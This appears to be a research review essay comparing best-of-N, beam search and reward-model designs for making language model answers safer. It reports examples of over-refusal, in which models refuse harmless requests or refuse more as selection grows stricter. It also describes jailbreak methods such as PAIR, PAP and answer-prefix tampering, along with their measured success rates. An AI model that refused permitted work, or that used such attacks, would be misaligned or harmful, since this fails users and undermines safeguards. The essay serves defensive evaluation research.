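| Discriminative ORM | Weakest | About level with the discriminative PRM |
| Discriminative PRM | Better than the discriminative ORM | About level with the discriminative ORM |
| Generative ORM | Best, by a small margin | Best overall |
| Generative PRM | Close behind the generative ORM | Not competitive |

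In mathematics, discriminative PRMs again outperformed discriminative ORMs, and one small discriminative ORM did worse than majority voting. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the PRMs no longer had an advantage. The overall pattern was the same for solutions from five different policy models. In a revised version of the paper, Lee and colleagues added graduate-level science questions, medical questions and law exams, and tried a reward model built on the newer Qwen3-8B. They report the same overall pattern.

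They give several explanations, and the evidence for them varies. The simplest concerns length. If a PRM has a 2% chance of wrongly condemning each correct step, and one condemned step is enough to sink a solution, it will sink 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 45% of correct 30-step solutions. Lee and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. For a solution with T steps, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a discriminative PRM's score is at least

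(σ² − 2γ) × T

where σ² is the least amount of random error in each step and γ limits how far errors in different steps can cancel. For an ORM, they derive an upper limit that doesn't contain T.

The contrast comes partly from the assumptions. The theorem assumes that an ORM's random error stays below a fixed limit however long the solution is, but an ORM might well be less accurate on long solutions too. The theorem also multiplies the step scores, whereas the main experiments used the lowest one. According to the revised paper, using the lowest score, the average, the product or only the last score gave similar results. If the main problem were errors accumulating from step to step, we would expect the last score alone to do noticeably better.

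The measurements fit the theory for only one kind of PRM. Lee and colleagues compared the average number of steps in each subject with the improvement over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, and mildly positive for both ORMs. With 14 subjects, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the generative PRM's correlation is significant. Length had a clearer effect in a different test, where the reward models were used to classify individual solutions as correct or incorrect. Both kinds of PRM fell well behind the ORMs as solutions got longer.

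Another explanation is that models sometimes correct themselves. PRM training usually assumes that once a step is wrong, everything after it is wrong as well. But in ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with labelled steps, 15.3% of the cases contained a wrong step and still reached the correct answer. Both kinds of PRM judged these badly, and larger PRMs did worse on them than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the assumption more thoroughly. (For safety the assumption may be less of a mistake, since an answer that reveals something dangerous can't take it back.)

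Label quality is a further problem. Human experts who can check every step of a legal argument are expensive, so developers use language models to label the steps. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the step labels in mathematics data, the discriminative PRM deteriorated sharply, while the generative ORM held up. The generative PRM also held up, so something else must explain its failure across subjects. Its training data included an assessment only if it agreed with the label of every step up to the first error, which is less likely for long solutions. This filter left it with 94,156 training examples, too few of them long, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM.

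The generative ORM's better results required more compute. With 16 candidates and 10 assessments of each, it writes 160 assessments to choose one answer, whereas a discriminative model reads each candidate once. The comparison used the same number of candidates for each model but not the same compute, and a developer using a discriminative ORM could consider many more candidates with the same compute. Lee and colleagues recommend discriminative models when compute or response time is limited, and the discriminative PRM in particular when solutions are short and the labels are clean.

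This matters for the choice between best-of-N and beam search because an ORM can't guide a beam search. If ORMs are at least as good as PRMs outside mathematics, the case for best-of-N is simpler there. But Lee and colleagues selected only among finished solutions, and Zeng and colleagues ran beam search without an ORM for comparison. An experiment comparing best-of-N using an ORM with beam search using a PRM, on law or medicine and at equal compute, would be more informative than either study.

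### The same problems in another language

The gains in mathematics shrank when the problems were given in other languages, which should be the easiest kind of transfer because the mathematics and the answers stay the same. In *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, one small model gained about 20 points on problems from the AIME contest in English, but only 1.94 points on average in other languages.

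The 20 points came from making the model reason for longer before it answered, not from selecting among several answers. The paper reports a similar pattern for selection with ORMs and PRMs. This is probably because a small model rarely finds the correct solution in a language it knows poorly, which limits what any method can gain. The reward model may also score such solutions less accurately. The first problem calls for a better policy model, and the second for a better reward model.

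Of the three things that might transfer, the size of the gain seems to transfer least. It depends on how often the policy model succeeds, how reliably the judge evaluates answers in the subject, and which baseline the experimenter chose. VersaPRM's gain over majority voting ranged from 1.5 points in history to 7.9 in law, with the same policy model and number of samples. Developers therefore have no good basis for expecting the improvement seen on a mathematics benchmark to reappear in legal advice, let alone in refusals.

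### What retraining needs

VersaPRM's success suggests that developers could build a PRM for a new subject by collecting questions, having one language model write solutions and another label the steps, and then training on the labelled solutions. The labelling step relies on correct answers, which are not available in every subject. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model marked the first bad step in a solution, its prompt included the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps.

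Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample of the labels by hand, using 30 questions with one solution marked correct and two marked wrong for each. They agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "wrong" ones. They then removed the answer and the definitions from the prompt and had the same solutions labelled again. Agreement fell to 7% for the solutions originally marked correct and to 62% for the others. Because they removed both at once, the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from losing the answer. But they attribute much of the labeller's accuracy to the answer, and it's hard to see how definitions alone could replace it.

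Lee and colleagues also used only questions with checkable outcomes, and they warn that their ranking of reward models may not hold for open-ended writing. Unlike an exam question, a request for advice on a dangerous topic doesn't come with a correct answer that a developer can put into the labeller's prompt, so in STAIR the policy model had to rate its own answers without one.

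## Do best-of-N and beam search produce better refusals?

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared best-of-N with other safeguards as early as 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers to provoke an AI assistant into harmful statements, a practice called red teaming. The workers did not know which of four kinds of model they were talking to. Two kinds were guided only by example conversations in their prompts. The third wrote 16 answers at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier attacks picked the two least harmful. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning to score well with the same reward model. Workers always saw two answers per turn and chose the more harmful one, so the version with selection was slightly weaker than true best-of-16.

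After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The version with selection was the hardest to attack by these ratings at all three model sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. At the largest size, selection and reinforcement learning did equally well by the reward model's scores. Those scores are weaker evidence because the same reward model had picked the answers in the selection version and been used to train the reinforcement learning version. The workers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are subjective. When three reviewers reread 1,000 conversations with two of the other models, their agreement on which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair.

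Ganguli and colleagues suspected that selection worked largely by favouring evasive answers. Such answers don't help an attacker, but they are hardly better refusals. The experiment also tested only N = 16, so it can't show whether answers get safer with more compute.

### What search added to STAIR

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues studied that question with a model that was already much safer, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after its three rounds of training. They added a PRM built from the same search trees and tested the combination on StrongReject's forbidden prompts, using two jailbreaks. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request until one of the rewrites gets past the tested model's safeguards. In the version of PAP they used, the request includes a misleading explanation of its purpose.

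Beam search raised the model's average goodness score from 0.8798, with one greedy answer per prompt, to 0.9391, roughly halving the distance to a perfect score. If the test used all 313 prompts under both jailbreaks, the gain is equivalent to changing 37 of the 626 answers from fully harmful to refusals, which is too many to attribute to chance.

Most of the improvement must have come from a higher score against PAIR. Before the search, the model scored 0.7919 against PAIR and 0.9677 against PAP. Even a perfect score against PAP would have added only 0.016 to the average, so the score against PAIR must have risen to at least 0.878. Search therefore helped most against PAIR, where the trained model was weakest and so had the most room to improve.

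Zhang and colleagues report about the same gain, 0.06, for best-of-N with the same number of generated steps. Beam search had no clear advantage, which is unsurprising when a refusal has only two or three steps.

On AlpacaEval, the trained model won 38.66% of comparisons with the GPT-4 baseline, up from 25.55% before any of the training. Each search method added a little over 3 points. This gain is less certain than the safety gain, because with 805 instructions the sampling error of a single win rate can be as large as 1.7 points. Both versions answered the same instructions, so the error of the difference should be smaller than for two unrelated tests, but 3 points is still not a wide margin.

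The single answers came from greedy decoding, while the search drew its candidates at a temperature of 0.6. A small part of either gain could come from this difference rather than from selection. Comparing the search with a single answer sampled at 0.6 would rule this out.

The comparison with commercial models drew the most attention to these results. Under the same two jailbreaks, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 0.9359, Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 0.6648 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.3772. The small model with beam search scored 0.0032 higher than Claude 3.5, the equivalent of two fully harmful answers out of 626, so the two were roughly level. The comparison was uneven, because the small model had several attempts at each answer and had been trained on other jailbreak prompts. The figures also date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three commercial ones.

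### How much of the claim of transfer survives?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from these results that the effect of test-time scaling "can generalize from math and coding" to more general scenarios like safety. The results do show that selection can work without an answer key, since a PRM trained on a model's own ratings picked answers that a different model, GPT-4o, judged to be safer. But the experiment covers only one model and two benchmarks, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

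The same training worked on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which reached a goodness score of 0.8486, but Zhang and colleagues did not try search on that model. They also did not report search results for their other safety tests. Search could have improved almost nothing on some of those tests, because the trained Llama model already had a perfect score on StrongReject's prompts without a jailbreak and refused 99% of XSTest's harmful prompts.

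WildChat would have been a more useful test. It is a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Zhang and colleagues selected 219 highly toxic prompts from it, and the trained model refused only 69.86% of them, leaving much room for improvement. These prompts are also closer to what a public service receives than machine-written jailbreaks are. Raising this refusal rate through search would be better evidence of practical value than improving the StrongReject score by another few hundredths.

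The policy model was also unusually well suited to search. It already reasoned in separate steps, and the PRM had been trained on text written by earlier versions of the same model. An ordinary chat model may refuse in a single sentence, in which case beam search is the same as best-of-N. The experiment can't show how much of the gain would remain with a policy model that doesn't reason in separate steps.

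The score also measures only part of what makes a refusal good. For training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write refusals of at most one sentence, without further guidance for the user. Such a refusal gets full marks on StrongReject, as would one that explained the problem and suggested somewhere to get help. The higher score therefore shows that the model withheld harmful help more often, but not whether its refusals were any better. The search runs also included no test of over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from refusing more harmless requests.

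The search procedure carried over from mathematics, but we can't tell whether the gain was as large, because a goodness score and a percentage of correct answers measure different things.

### Search with an ordinary guard model

In *SAFFRON-1* (June 2025), Qiu, Li and colleagues reached a less favourable result for beam search. Their policy model was Llama 3 8B, an ordinary chat model without STAIR's training. Instead of a purpose-built PRM, they used Llama Guard 3 1B, a small Meta model that classifies whether an answer is safe. The attack tampers with the start of the answer. The model could write at most 32 tokens (roughly 25 words) per prompt, and every search method had a compute budget equal to the average number of floating-point operations that best-of-32 needed.

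The table gives the attack success rate on two sets of harmful prompts. The last column shows the percentage by which each method reduced that rate on the harder set, compared with no defense.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI | Share removed on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.660 | 0.897 | |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.435 | 0.794 | 11% |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 | 15% |
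| Best-of-32 | 0.285 | 0.582 | 35% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 | 54% |

Every method did better than no defence, and best-of-N clearly did better than Rebase, a published variant of beam search, on both sets. On HEx-PHI the gap between the two was nearly 18 points, far more than chance would explain with a few hundred prompts. The NeurIPS conference lists the work as *Efficient Inference Scaling for Safety Assurance*, which still claims that established tree searches fall short of best-of-N for safety.

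Best-of-N still did much worse than a simple calculation predicts. If every answer independently had an 89.7% chance of being harmful, all 32 answers to a prompt would be harmful only 3% of the time, so a perfect judge would bring the attack success rate down to that level. The measured rate was 58%. Either the model gives harmful answers to some prompts almost every time, or Llama Guard often fails to pick a safe answer when there is one, but the published rates don't show which.

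The results are hard to extend to real conversations because answers were limited to 32 tokens, or about 25 words. That is enough to show that a model has started to refuse, but not that it would keep refusing. A model can decline in its first sentence and still provide the dangerous details later.

### Scoring every possible next token at once

The method with the lowest rates, which shares the paper's name, is also a form of beam search. It builds the answer one token at a time and differs from ordinary beam search mainly in its reward model.

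Suppose the search keeps four partial answers, and each has 20 plausible next tokens. An ordinary PRM has to score all 80 extended answers to find the best four. The reward model in SAFFRON-1 reads only the four existing partial answers. For each, it outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, much as a language model outputs a probability for every token. The search looks up the 80 scores it needs and keeps the four highest-scoring answers, so it calls the reward model four times instead of 80. Qiu, Li and colleagues call this a multifurcation reward model because it scores all the branches at a fork together.

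To keep the text readable, the search considers only the policy model's most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until together they account for about 80% of the total. The reward model then determines which of these tokens look safest.

Training such a model seems to require a score for every possible next token after every partial answer, which would be very expensive. Qiu, Li and colleagues avoid this by using only the tokens that actually come next in a collection of existing conversations. Llama Guard first scores each conversation after every token, which yields about 4 million scores. If s is the text so far and a is the token that follows it, the training minimises

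(M(s)ₐ − R(sa))²

where M(s)ₐ is the new model's score for a, and R(sa) is Llama Guard's score for the text with a added. Each example corrects a single entry in a list of many thousands. But different conversations continue in different ways, so over the whole collection the model gets practice with most common tokens. Llama Guard's scores ran from −10 to +10, and the new model's predictions were mostly within 1 of them.

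Tokens that never appear in the collection get no such correction, so the model's scores for them could be anything, and the search therefore never selects them. Many of these tokens belong to languages other than English, so a user who writes in one of those languages could get a poor answer or none. The model also works only with policy models that divide text into the same tokens, so a developer who switches to a different family of models has to train a new scoring model.

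More compute made this search steadily safer. The table shows the attack success rate on HEx-PHI as the beam width doubles.

| Beam width | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.827 | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.558 | 0.497 | 0.382 | 0.336 |

Each doubling of the width lowers the attack success rate by about 8 points on average. The trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as in many studies of mathematics. At a width of 64, a third of the attacks still succeed. The policy model had no special training against this attack, so its starting point was much worse than STAIR's.

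Qiu, Li and colleagues also looked at the wording of the refusals, which most studies ignore. They compared their search method, SAFFRON-1, with DeepAlign, which trains a model to resist the same attack. They found that 77% of DeepAlign's answers contained the same opening phrase of refusal. SAFFRON-1's answers vary more in the printed examples, and one reply to a question about self-harm encourages honest conversations and seeking support. Some other refusals are safe but oddly worded, such as one that begins "As a professional ethics enthusiast". Selecting each word for its safety score may well produce such phrases. The examples suggest that SAFFRON-1 produces better refusals, but the paper doesn't establish this because it reports neither a measure of how varied they are nor human ratings of them.

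### Who counted the harmful answers?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that any measurement of a defence depends on how researchers define and detect a successful attack. With best-of-N and beam search, the measurement also depends on whether the judge is independent of the model that selected the answers.

STAIR used separate models to select answers and to grade them. The PRM used for selection was trained on the Llama model's ratings of its own answers, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers using StrongReject's published criteria. GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning examples used to first teach the Llama model its format, so the two models may share some tendencies. But StrongReject's criteria specifically cover whether an answer refuses and how usable its contents are, so shared stylistic preferences are less likely to affect the grades.

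Qiu, Li and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which a separate language model judges whether an answer is safe, but they do not name the judge behind SAFFRON-1's attack success rates. The judge may therefore not have been independent of Llama Guard, which guided the searches. If Llama Guard was also the judge, the rates measure only how often each search failed to find an answer that Llama Guard accepted. The figure for best-of-32 would then mean that Llama Guard rejected all 32 answers on 58% of the prompts. It would not count harmful answers that Llama Guard wrongly accepted.

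This would reduce SAFFRON-1's lead the most, because it applies the strongest selection, one token at a time, and so has the most opportunities to find text that passes the filter without being safe. The weak result for beam search would still hold in some form, because beam search fell behind even when scored by the model that guided it, so it evidently did not search well. The authors have said they would release the reward model and its training data, so another group could repeat the comparison with a judge that had no part in the selection.

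### Attackers who respond to the defence

An attacker who gets a refusal can try something else, but a test with a fixed set of disguised requests doesn't account for this. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the STAIR model and a baseline model receive the same jailbreak, so the attacks were apparently not tailored to either model or to the search.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports a small test using PAIR, an attacker that could revise its attack over up to eight turns. The targets were two small models that had learned from larger ones to reason about safety before answering, an approach called deliberative alignment. The table shows the attack success rates.

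| Model | Ordinary instruction training | Deliberative alignment, one answer | Deliberative alignment, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 18% | 18% |

The training made a large difference, but the selection made almost none. The test was meant to check that selection did not weaken the trained defence, and it didn't. The result gives little reason to hope that selection would strengthen the defence. However, the selection rule was new and based on tracing unsafe behaviour to the base model, so a good safety reward model might have done better.

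Selection would plausibly help less against an attacker who keeps revising the prompt. A fixed jailbreak that works half the time leaves plenty of safe candidates, but repeated revision can lead to a prompt on which nearly every candidate is harmful. But the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment could also change their approach from turn to turn, and they still found the version with selection hardest to attack. However, they usually stopped after four turns or fewer, and the reward model had been trained on the same kind of attacks it then faced.

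### Why beam search kept up in one study and fell behind in the other

Zhang and colleagues found beam search about as good as best-of-N, while Qiu, Li and colleagues found it much worse. Nobody has run both set-ups with the same policy model and the same attack, so most explanations for the disagreement are inferences from differences between the studies.

Qiu, Li and colleagues blame the compute needed for scoring. Llama Guard has an eighth as many parameters as their policy model, so it needs about an eighth as much compute to process a token as the policy model needs to generate one. In best-of-N, it processes each answer once, which adds 12.5% to the compute used for generation. If a beam search scores a 32-token answer after every token and reprocesses it from the beginning each time, the guard has to process 16.5 times as much text. Scoring then adds over 200%, and the search uses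 2.7 times as much compute as best-of-N to generate the same amount of text. The compute that best-of-N uses for 32 answers is enough for about 12 with this beam search. Caching the guard's earlier work would remove nearly all of the difference.

The choice of compute measure matters much less for STAIR. When a refusal has two steps and the PRM is as large as the policy model, beam search needs only 25% more arithmetic than best-of-N, even without caching. If Zhang and colleagues had counted operations, beam search would probably have looked only slightly worse.

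Of these explanations, cost is the only one with a direct experiment behind it, and the experiment is small. Qiu, Li and colleagues varied the number of successors in a standard beam search on a tenth of HEx-PHI. With two successors per partial answer, the attack success rate was 0.781 at a cost of 122 trillion operations. With four, it was 0.562 at a cost of 320 trillion. They conclude that more exploration makes the search less efficient, using the measure

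log(upper limit on compute / compute used) / attack success rate

By this measure, efficiency fell from 1.80 to 0.80. But the researchers choose the upper limit, which here was 500 trillion operations. With any limit above roughly 3,800 trillion, four successors would be more efficient than two on the same results. The rates are also consistent with a sample of only 32 prompts. The experiment does show that additional successors made answers safer and took a lot of computation, but this is a weaker finding than the dilemma the paper describes.

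The success of SAFFRON-1 is better evidence for the compute explanation. It also searches token by token, using approximations of Llama Guard's scores for unfinished answers. If those scores were worthless, the search should have failed, but it beat best-of-32 at equal compute once each call to the reward model covered every next token. SAFFRON-1 also chooses its candidate tokens differently and shares cached work between partial answers, which could also have contributed to the gain. If Llama Guard was also used to judge the final answers, the result shows only that its scores for unfinished answers predict its scores for finished ones.

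Another explanation is that the two reward models differ in how well they judge unfinished text. STAIR's PRM was trained on partial answers and the quality of their possible endings. Llama Guard classifies answers, and ten harmless words are little evidence that the next twenty will be harmless. The TreeBoN experiments found that ordinary reward models score partial answers inaccurately, but the prompts in those experiments were about general helpfulness. The explanation is still an inference for refusals, because no one has scored the same partial answers with both models.

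Step length may also matter. A block of STAIR's reasoning often states whether the request is dangerous, so the PRM can compare a plan to refuse with a plan to comply. A single token seldom contains enough information for that comparison. Longer steps also mean fewer rounds of scoring, so the effect of step length is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of computation. An experiment would have to vary the step length while keeping the policy model and PRM the same, and neither study did this.

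Qiu, Li and colleagues also suggest that beam search falls behind best-of-N because open-ended answers about safety can't be checked by a majority vote among final answers, as answers in mathematics can. This reason is less convincing than the others, since best-of-N can't use such a vote either. The lack of a vote could explain why both methods do worse on refusals than on equations, but not why beam search does worse than best-of-N.

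Best-of-N is therefore the better starting point for a developer who has only an ordinary guard model, because it needs one score per answer and did better at equal compute. Beam search becomes a reasonable alternative if the developer has a PRM trained on partial answers or can score them with much less compute, although even with STAIR's purpose-built PRM it only matched best-of-N.

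## Can selection make answers safer without making them less helpful?

If a system selects answers only for safety, it can improve most easily by refusing more often. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program, and 95% of the policy model's answers explain how, while 5% refuse because of the word "kill". If the reward model scores refusals even slightly higher than explanations, the system refuses whenever its candidates include a refusal. Extra compute then makes the system worse, raising the refusal rate from 5% with one sample to 56% with 16 and 96% with 64.

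Safety training can also teach a model to refuse everything. To prevent this, Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts into the training and reward helpful answers to them. The score used to select answers similarly needs to reward helpful answers to harmless prompts.

A model that refuses fewer harmless requests does not necessarily comply with more harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both rates in 21 models and found almost no correlation between them (−0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Some models seemed to react to the topic of a request rather than to what the user wanted. Llama 3 8B, for example, declined to build a website because it would feature "debatable content". With only 21 models, the true correlation could still be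 as large as 0.4 in either direction. Comparing different models also can't show what happens when a developer makes selection stricter for one model, where a trade-off is more likely.

### Three ways to use two scores

A selector can use one score that covers both safety and helpfulness. It can also subtract a harm penalty from a helpfulness score, or reject answers that look unsafe and rank the rest by helpfulness.

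*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. One answer suggests mixing two household cleaners, which would release a toxic gas. Another suggests baking soda and vinegar, and a third refuses. The table adds invented helpfulness and harm scores to this example and shows the helpfulness score minus the harm score times a weight.

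| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two household cleaners | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
| Baking soda and vinegar | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | −0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any weight between about 0.14 and 5 selects the baking soda and vinegar answer. A lower weight selects the toxic gas answer, and a higher one selects the refusal. The acceptable range depends on the candidates, so a weight that works for this prompt may be too high or too low for the next.

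A filter that rejects answers with a harm score above 1 also selects the baking soda answer, while a limit of 0.3 leaves only the refusal. Once an answer passes the filter, its harm score no longer matters. If the safety model mistakenly gave the toxic gas answer a harm score of 0.8, that answer would pass the limit of 1 and be selected as the most helpful. A penalty with a weight of 2 would still select the baking soda answer, which would score 1.5 against 1.4 for the toxic gas answer.

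When a reward model gives each answer a single combined score, its training has already set the balance between safety and helpfulness. STAIR's formula sets this balance when the training answers are rated, by placing every safe answer above every unsafe one. A general reward model learns the balance from people's preferences, and a developer can't adjust it without retraining the model.

### One score for both kinds of request

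Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested general reward models on harmful and harmless prompts. They took the harmful prompts from HEx-PHI and began each answer with an agreeable sentence to discourage a refusal. Llama Guard 3 then judged whether the answers were harmful. For the harmless prompts, they used the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and counted refusals by searching for common refusal phrases.

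They paired Llama 3.1 8B with a strong reward model from the Skywork series, and Llama 3.2 3B with a weaker one, GRM.

| Method | 8B: attack success rate | 8B: harmless prompts refused | 3B: attack success rate | 3B: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 54.0% | 6.0% | 67.8% | 1.6% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| Beam search | 34.9% | 1.6% | 63.5% | 0.8% |
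| Gradient guidance | 26.2% | 3.6% | 59.4% | 1.2% |

For the 8B model, best-of-64 made attacks succeed about a third less often and reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 15 out of 250 to one. Both can improve together because a general reward model can give a low score to a refusal when the request is harmless and to a compliant answer when the request is dangerous. Helpfulness also improved on 150 conversational prompts, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the selected answers an average of 8.67, compared with 8.03 for single answers.

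The 3B model's answers also became more helpful (the average score rose from 7.66 to 8.11), but they were hardly any safer. The attack success rate fell by 1.9 points, about as much as results varied between runs, and refusals fell from four prompts to two. Both the policy model and the reward model were weaker in this pairing, so the experiment can't show which one limited the gain in safety.

The count of refusals may also be too low. A reply that politely changes the subject contains no standard refusal phrase, so it counts as compliance. If the reward model scores such replies higher than blunt refusals, selection could lower the measured refusal rate without helping the user.

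The beam search in this study kept six partial answers, tried six successors for each and scored them every 30 tokens. It matched best-of-64 on attacks with the 8B model, whereas Qiu, Li and colleagues had found beam search far behind on prompts from the same set. Their attack was similar, but their reward model was a small guard model and their answers stopped at 32 tokens. However, beam search was slower than best-of-64, taking 327 minutes rather than 201 on 100 conversational prompts.

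Lin and Zhang's own method changes what the model writes as well as choosing among the results. It watches the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p

which is high when many tokens are plausible. In the safety tests the threshold was 1.5, roughly the entropy of four or five equally likely tokens. Each time the entropy reaches the threshold, a new segment of the answer begins. The method uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which opening token would raise the score most, inserts that token and lets the policy model continue. It tries up to eight versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest score.

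This can produce safe text that the policy model would rarely write by itself. In a separate test, removing the gradient and sampling the segments in the normal way raised the attack success rate from 26.0% to 38.0%, so the inserted tokens account for most of the advantage over best-of-64.

The method blocked more attacks than best-of-64 but refused nine harmless prompts instead of one. Several of the nine asked for private details about fictional characters, such as Minnie Mouse's home address. Lin and Zhang consider such refusals a minor drawback compared with the benefit of blocking more attacks, but whether they are minor depends on how common each kind of request is. If harmless prompts that look dangerous are ten times as common as attacks, the method refuses about four more harmless prompts for each additional attack it blocks.

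### How LARA chooses the weight on harm

A developer who penalizes harm has to choose the penalty's weight, which determines how much helpfulness to give up for less harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) introduces Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which lets the developer set a limit on average harm instead and calculates the weight from that limit.

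The method needs a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, with lower costs for safer answers. Best-of-N then selects the answer with the highest

r − λc

where λ is the weight on harm. To find λ, Chittepu and colleagues took 2,000 prompts and generated 20 answers to each. For any trial value of λ, each answer gets a share of the total weight for its prompt, in proportion to

e^((r − λc)/β)

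Here β controls how far the weighted answers can move from the policy model's usual answers. The calculation then averages the cost of the weighted answers over all prompts. Raising λ never raises this average, so a binary search can quickly find the λ at which the average equals the limit. If the average is below the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

For example, suppose β is 1 and a prompt has two equally likely answers. One is bold, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the other is careful, with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Without a penalty, the bold answer gets 73% of the weight and the average cost is 1.19. Lowering the average cost to a limit of 0 means cutting the bold answer's share to a third, which requires λ = 0.56. Best-of-N then scores the bold answer at 1.87 and the careful one at 2.56.

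Best-of-N would therefore choose the careful answer whenever both were available, and the average cost would be well below 0. Best-of-N can be stricter than the limit requires because it always takes the top score, while the calculation assumes a weighted mixture. The table shows how close the two came for Llama-3.2-3B with 20 candidates.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost of selected answers |
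|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

The selected answers met every achievable limit. Lowering the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 increased the weight tenfold but reduced the average cost by only 0.14, because few safer answers remained among the candidates.

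Chittepu and colleagues used a limit of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, which gave weights of about 0.6 and 2.0. They report that smaller weights violated the limits and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The table suggests a slightly less exact boundary, since by interpolation a weight of about 0.42 would already have met Llama's limit. Part of this margin is probably deliberate. They estimated each weight many times from resampled data and used a value near the top of the range, in case real prompts differed from the calibration prompts.

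The cost model was trained on preference pairs, so a cost of −4 doesn't correspond to any known rate of harmful answers, and the limit is not an absolute standard of safety. The limits differ between the two models because Llama already had a low average cost and Qwen did not. A limit on the average also allows a few very harmful answers if enough others are harmless. Chittepu and colleagues cite work showing that controlling the expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

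### Two judges disagree about the result

To test whether the weight mattered, the researchers compared LARA's λ against no penalty and against a larger penalty. The 1,024 test prompts for Llama came from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA's reward and cost models were also trained on this dataset.

One evaluation scored answers with a different pair of reward and cost models, from the Beaver series. Best-of-20 without a penalty chose answers that received very high harm scores. LARA's weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among methods that left the policy model unchanged, and a larger weight reduced helpfulness while adding little safety. Safe RLHF, which trains the policy model with a reward and a cost model, achieved a better balance than LARA.

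In the other evaluation, GPT-4o-mini rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Its ratings of the best-of-20 answers hardly changed whether selection used no penalty, LARA's penalty weight or the larger one. Safe RLHF again did better.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute the flat ratings to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across all methods, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, so it may have rated general quality both times. They therefore recommend using the Beaver models to measure the trade-off. But the Beaver models come from the same line of research as the preference data, and they may favor the same kinds of answers as the models that made the selection. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, the independent judge, showed no benefit. Human ratings of the answers at each weight could settle the disagreement between the two sets of ratings.

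The BeaverTails tests also don't include a set of harmless prompts like XSTest's. A lower helpfulness score shows that a penalty makes answers less helpful, but not whether users start getting refusals to harmless requests.

LARA's combined score can also guide a search that selects one token at a time, although the calculation of λ then loses its exact meaning. In these tests, learning to predict the future reward of unfinished text worked much better than scoring the text with a reward model for complete answers. TreeBoN's experiments had also shown that ordinary reward models score unfinished text poorly.

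### What "almost surely safe" means

LARA limits harm on average, whereas *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit for every answer. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a harm budget and deducts any estimated harm from it as the text is generated.

If the budget is 10 and the first three steps cost 2, 3 and 6, the remaining budget goes from 8 to 5 to −1. Costs can't be negative, so a reassuring sentence later in the answer can't restore the budget. (The full method also discounts later costs, which this example leaves out.)

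In the theory, an answer that uses up its budget gets an infinite penalty. A policy with any chance of producing such an answer, even one in a billion, therefore has an infinite expected penalty. So a policy with a finite expected penalty stays within the budget with probability one, which mathematicians call "almost surely".

The proof takes the cost model as given and requires it to score unfinished text. "Safe" means only that an answer's total cost stays within the chosen budget, so a dangerous answer satisfies the guarantee if the cost model gives it a low cost. The proof also assumes that some policy has a finite expected penalty, so there must be some way to answer within the budget.

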